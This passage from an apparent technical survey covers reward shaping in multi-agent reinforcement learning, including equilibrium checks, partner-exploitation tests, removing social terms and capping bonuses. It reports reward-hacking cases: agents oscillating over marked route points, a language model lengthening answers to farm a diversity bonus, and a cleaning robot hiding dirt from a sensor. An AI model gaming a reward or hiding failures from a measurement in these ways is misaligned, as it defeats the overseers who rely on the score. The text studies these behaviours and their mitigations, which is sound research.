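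The diagnostics measure how unevenly the extra reward is split between the agents, how closely their extra rewards rise and fall together, and how much one agent's actions reveal about the other's. The selection doesn't use these measures, which is sensible because they are ambiguous. For example, the link between the agents' actions grew stronger in all four kitchens, but it would also be strong if the agents kept getting in each other's way.

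The table shows the average delivery reward per episode after two rounds.

| Kitchen | No shaping | Best of round 1 | Best of round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 | 180 | 188 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 | 55 | 103 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 102 | 153 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 | 322 | 381 |

The largest relative gains came in the two kitchens where agents had to pass ingredients to each other or take turns in a corridor. But each program had only one training run, and picking the best of eight favours lucky runs. Training new agents on the winning program would show how much of the gain was luck.

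Selecting shaped rewards by the original score rejects those that don't improve it, but doesn't show why the others do. The Overcooked agents already shared one reward, so there was no conflict of interest to remove. In a social dilemma, the designer would select on the group's total score, and the winning reward program might have raised it by changing the agents' incentives, and therefore the game they were playing.

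### When the environment reward is wrong too

ARMS (Abboud and Gal, 2026) trains a neural network to assign the shaping reward at every step. The network trains on pairs of recorded stretches of play and learns to give a higher total to the stretch that earned more environment reward. The agents then train on the network's reward alone.

Abboud and Gal prove that a new reward preserves the equilibria if it ranks each agent's possible histories exactly as the environment reward does and nothing in the game is random. In the stag hunt where a lone hunter gets −3, raising that payoff to 0 leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged, and both pure-strategy equilibria remain. But it can change an agent's choice when the agent is unsure what its partner will do. A selfish agent now hunts if it thinks its partner is more than 50% likely to hunt, whereas before the threshold was 80%.

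In the experiments, agents had to reach a series of goals on a crowded map. The environment reward was 0.01 for each step onto a marked point along an agent's route, delivered every 20 steps. With 16 agents and one of the two learning algorithms, ARMS raised the total environment reward during training from 1,213 to 2,156. But the trained agents together reached only about one goal every 500 steps, because they learned to step back and forth over the marked points. With a setting that made them explore more, they reached about one every 32 steps.

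A designer who compared methods by environment reward alone would have missed this. Abboud and Gal found it because they also counted goals.

### Changing the coefficient and the scale

Another test is to train new agents at many closely spaced coefficients and watch for sudden changes in behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, a designer who tried only w = 0, 0.5 and 1 would see defection and then cooperation, but would miss that one agent exploits the other when w is between 0.2 and 0.4.

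Results with a low weight on the shaped reward don't predict results with a high weight. In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), each agent received an added reward based on how it would fare against a copy of itself. Raising the weight on this reward first increased cooperation and then reduced it, because too much weight made learning noisy. Willis and colleagues report that one of their training runs became unstable when agents kept very little of their own reward.

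Cooperation can break down gradually, and the breakdown can depend on two settings at once. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test that varied both the temptation to defect and how much the agents explored, with 30 runs for each combination. Cooperation declined smoothly as either increased. When the agents explored little, they kept cooperating even if the payoffs favoured defection, so testing only at low exploration would have made cooperation look robust.

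The designer should also multiply all environment rewards by ten while keeping the social term unchanged, because a fixed social term that deters defection at one reward scale may fail to do so at another. None of these tests reveals a fault present at every setting.

### Changing the partners

Agents that train together may do well only with each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, an agent rewarded with the sum of both agents' rewards earns more by cooperating, even against a defector (5 instead of 2). Two such agents would score perfectly together, so a designer has to replace one of them with a selfish agent, an agent from a separate training run, or an agent built to do harm to find the weakness.

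In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) say that a good agent in such a test starts by cooperating, tries to avoid being exploited, and returns to cooperation when its partner does. A partner that always defects gives the agent no chance to return to cooperation, so the designer also needs one that defects for a while and then cooperates.

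Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, trained pairs of agents under many altered rewards to get a variety of partners. They then trained a new agent against half of the resulting policies and tested it on the other half. One test used a simplified version of Agar.io, an online game in which cells grow by eating smaller ones, and switched the partner from cooperative to competitive halfway through. After the switch, the new agent averaged 0.7, compared with 0.8 for a purely competitive agent and −0.2 for a purely cooperative one, though results varied widely between episodes or runs.

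Any fixed set of partners leaves out strategies that nobody thought of. A designer can test more thoroughly by freezing the trained agents and training a new agent to maximise its own environment reward when interacting with them. Because the other agents no longer learn, this is an ordinary single-agent problem. The table shows the result the new agent should reach in ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma.

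| Finished agent | Newcomer's reward if it always cooperates | Newcomer's highest possible reward | Finished agent's reward in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 | 50 | 0 |
| Copies the newcomer's last move | 30 | 32 | 27 |

The newcomer can exploit the second agent only by defecting in the last round. A designer could test for sabotage by training the newcomer to lower the finished agent's reward instead of raising its own.

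If the newcomer gains nothing, it may have failed to learn the best strategy, so the test can prove that agents are exploitable but cannot prove that they are not. Resistance to exploitation also does not mean that agents cooperate, since agents that always defect pass this test easily.

### Taking the social term away

The tests so far do not show whether a social term helped the agents learn or changed their objective. To find out, the designer can remove the term and continue training on the environment reward alone. If cooperation was already an equilibrium of the original game, it can survive, because no agent gains by abandoning it unilaterally. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, cooperation should break down, because each agent gains by defecting once the term is gone.

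Baumann and colleagues ran this test in three games. The learners trained with the planner for 4,000 episodes and without it for another 4,000. The table shows how likely both were to cooperate, averaged over ten runs.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never had a planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| With the planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| After its removal | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

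In the stag hunt, the learners needed the planner's help to start cooperating but continued without it. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated only while the planner was changing their incentives.

Mutual cooperation can survive many episodes of training even when it is not an equilibrium. In chicken, it was still more likely than not after 4,000 episodes, though results varied widely between runs. An agent gains only 0.5 by exploiting a cooperator in this version of the game, compared with 1 in the prisoner's dilemma, and a learner that almost always cooperates rarely tries anything else. Cooperation would probably have fallen further with more training.

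Even if an outcome lasts indefinitely after the shaping term is removed, the term may still have changed the game. In the four-appliance game of *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, the bonus preserved the pure-strategy equilibria but changed how often agents chose each action in the equilibrium where they randomise. Agents that had settled on a pure-strategy equilibrium could keep playing it after the bonus was removed, so the removal test would miss this change.

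Agents can also abandon a stable outcome after the reward switch because of prediction errors. Many learners use a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards, and after the switch its predictions still reflect the old reward. These errors could push the agents away from the outcome. Tang and colleagues therefore first train only the critic on the new reward while keeping the policies fixed.

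They remove the altered rewards as part of training. In a stag hunt with payoffs of 4 for hunting together, −10 for hunting alone, 3 for foraging while the partner hunts and 1 if both forage, they prove that ordinary learners starting from random policies learn to hunt together at most 16% of the time. If the designer instead trains pairs on ten randomly drawn payoff tables, the chance that at least one pair learns to hunt together is over 99%. The designer then picks the pair that does best in the original game and finishes training it there.

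In Agar.io, the best pair of agents had trained on fully shared rewards. After further training on their own rewards, they cooperated slightly less (2.0 times per episode instead of 2.2), hunted alone more, and raised their average reward from 3.8 to 4.3. The shared reward had helped them learn to cooperate but had also made them cooperate more than was useful.

### Limiting what an added reward can change

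Designers can also make the reward itself harder to exploit. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, point out that each added term gives the learner something new to exploit, while rewarding only the final result is harder to exploit but gives the learner less guidance. Four designs try to provide some of that guidance while limiting exploitation.

Converting the bonus to potential-based form preserves the equilibria, but it can also cancel the effect the designer wanted. In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on mathematics with a bonus for answers that differed from its other attempts. They used the diversity of the text so far as the potential and concluded that the bonus could not change the best policy. But the bonus never subtracts the finished answer's potential,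 so its total equals that answer's diversity and can change the best policy. Setting the final potential to zero would restore the guarantee, but every answer would then receive the same total bonus, which would have no effect because their training method scores whole answers.

**Giving the bonus only for correct answers** worked better for Hu and colleagues. When they gave it for every answer, the model wrote ever longer answers and its accuracy fell. Penalising length stopped the growth, but accuracy stayed poor. With the bonus limited to correct answers, the model averaged between 42.3 and 43.1 on six mathematics tests, depending on how they measured diversity, compared with 41.8 for the best rival exploration method. Under this rule, a wrong answer can never earn more than a correct one, as long as the bonus is not negative. However, a learner that never succeeds gets no help from the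 bonus.

**Capping the bonus** limits the damage it can do. Suppose the total bonus per episode is always between 0 and B, and the other agents' policies are fixed. Let J be the environment return, π* the policy with the highest J, and π′ the best policy under the shaped reward. Then

J(π*) ≤ J(π*) + bonus(π*) ≤ J(π′) + bonus(π′) ≤ J(π′) + B,

so the agent loses at most B of its environment return. The cap has to cover the whole episode, because an agent could otherwise collect a small bonus again and again, as the cyclist did. But a tight cap also limits the good a bonus can do. Exploiting a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma gains 2, so a bonus capped below 2 can't make mutual cooperation an equilibrium.

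**Replacing the bonus with a constraint** means forbidding certain behaviour or limiting how often it may occur. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) studied a single robot on a 5 × 5 grid with four patches of dirt. The robot could carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug, and its reward came from a sensor that counted squares that did not look dirty. Trained on this reward, the robot hid two patches and delivered none.

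Osei then subtracted 2 each time the robot hid dirt, and again if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended. The new robot had the same final sensor score of 23, but it hid nothing and delivered two patches. It also trained for longer and learned partly from demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the penalty may not fully explain the improvement. A fixed penalty is weaker than a constraint because a robot can accept the penalty if the gain is large enough. Osei proves that under a strict limit of K such events, the number of deliveries would be at least the rise in the sensor score minus K, but did not test such a limit. Both the penalty and the limit require the designer to list the forbidden behaviours in advance.

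### The need for a better measure

Osei's proof rests on an exact equation for this environment:

rise in sensor score = deliveries + penalised events.

A designer who can count the penalised events can subtract them from the rise in the sensor score to get the number of deliveries, the intended objective. The penalty works because the designer already has a better measure of deliveries than the sensor.

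The other tests and designs also depend on a separate measure of the intended objective. Counting goals exposed the fault in the pathfinding reward, and giving a bonus only for correct answers requires a way to check them. The measure can be one that is too slow or expensive for training, such as having an inspector look under the rug in a few episodes. Without such a measure, a designer can tell that a social term changed the agents' behaviour, but not whether the change was an improvement.
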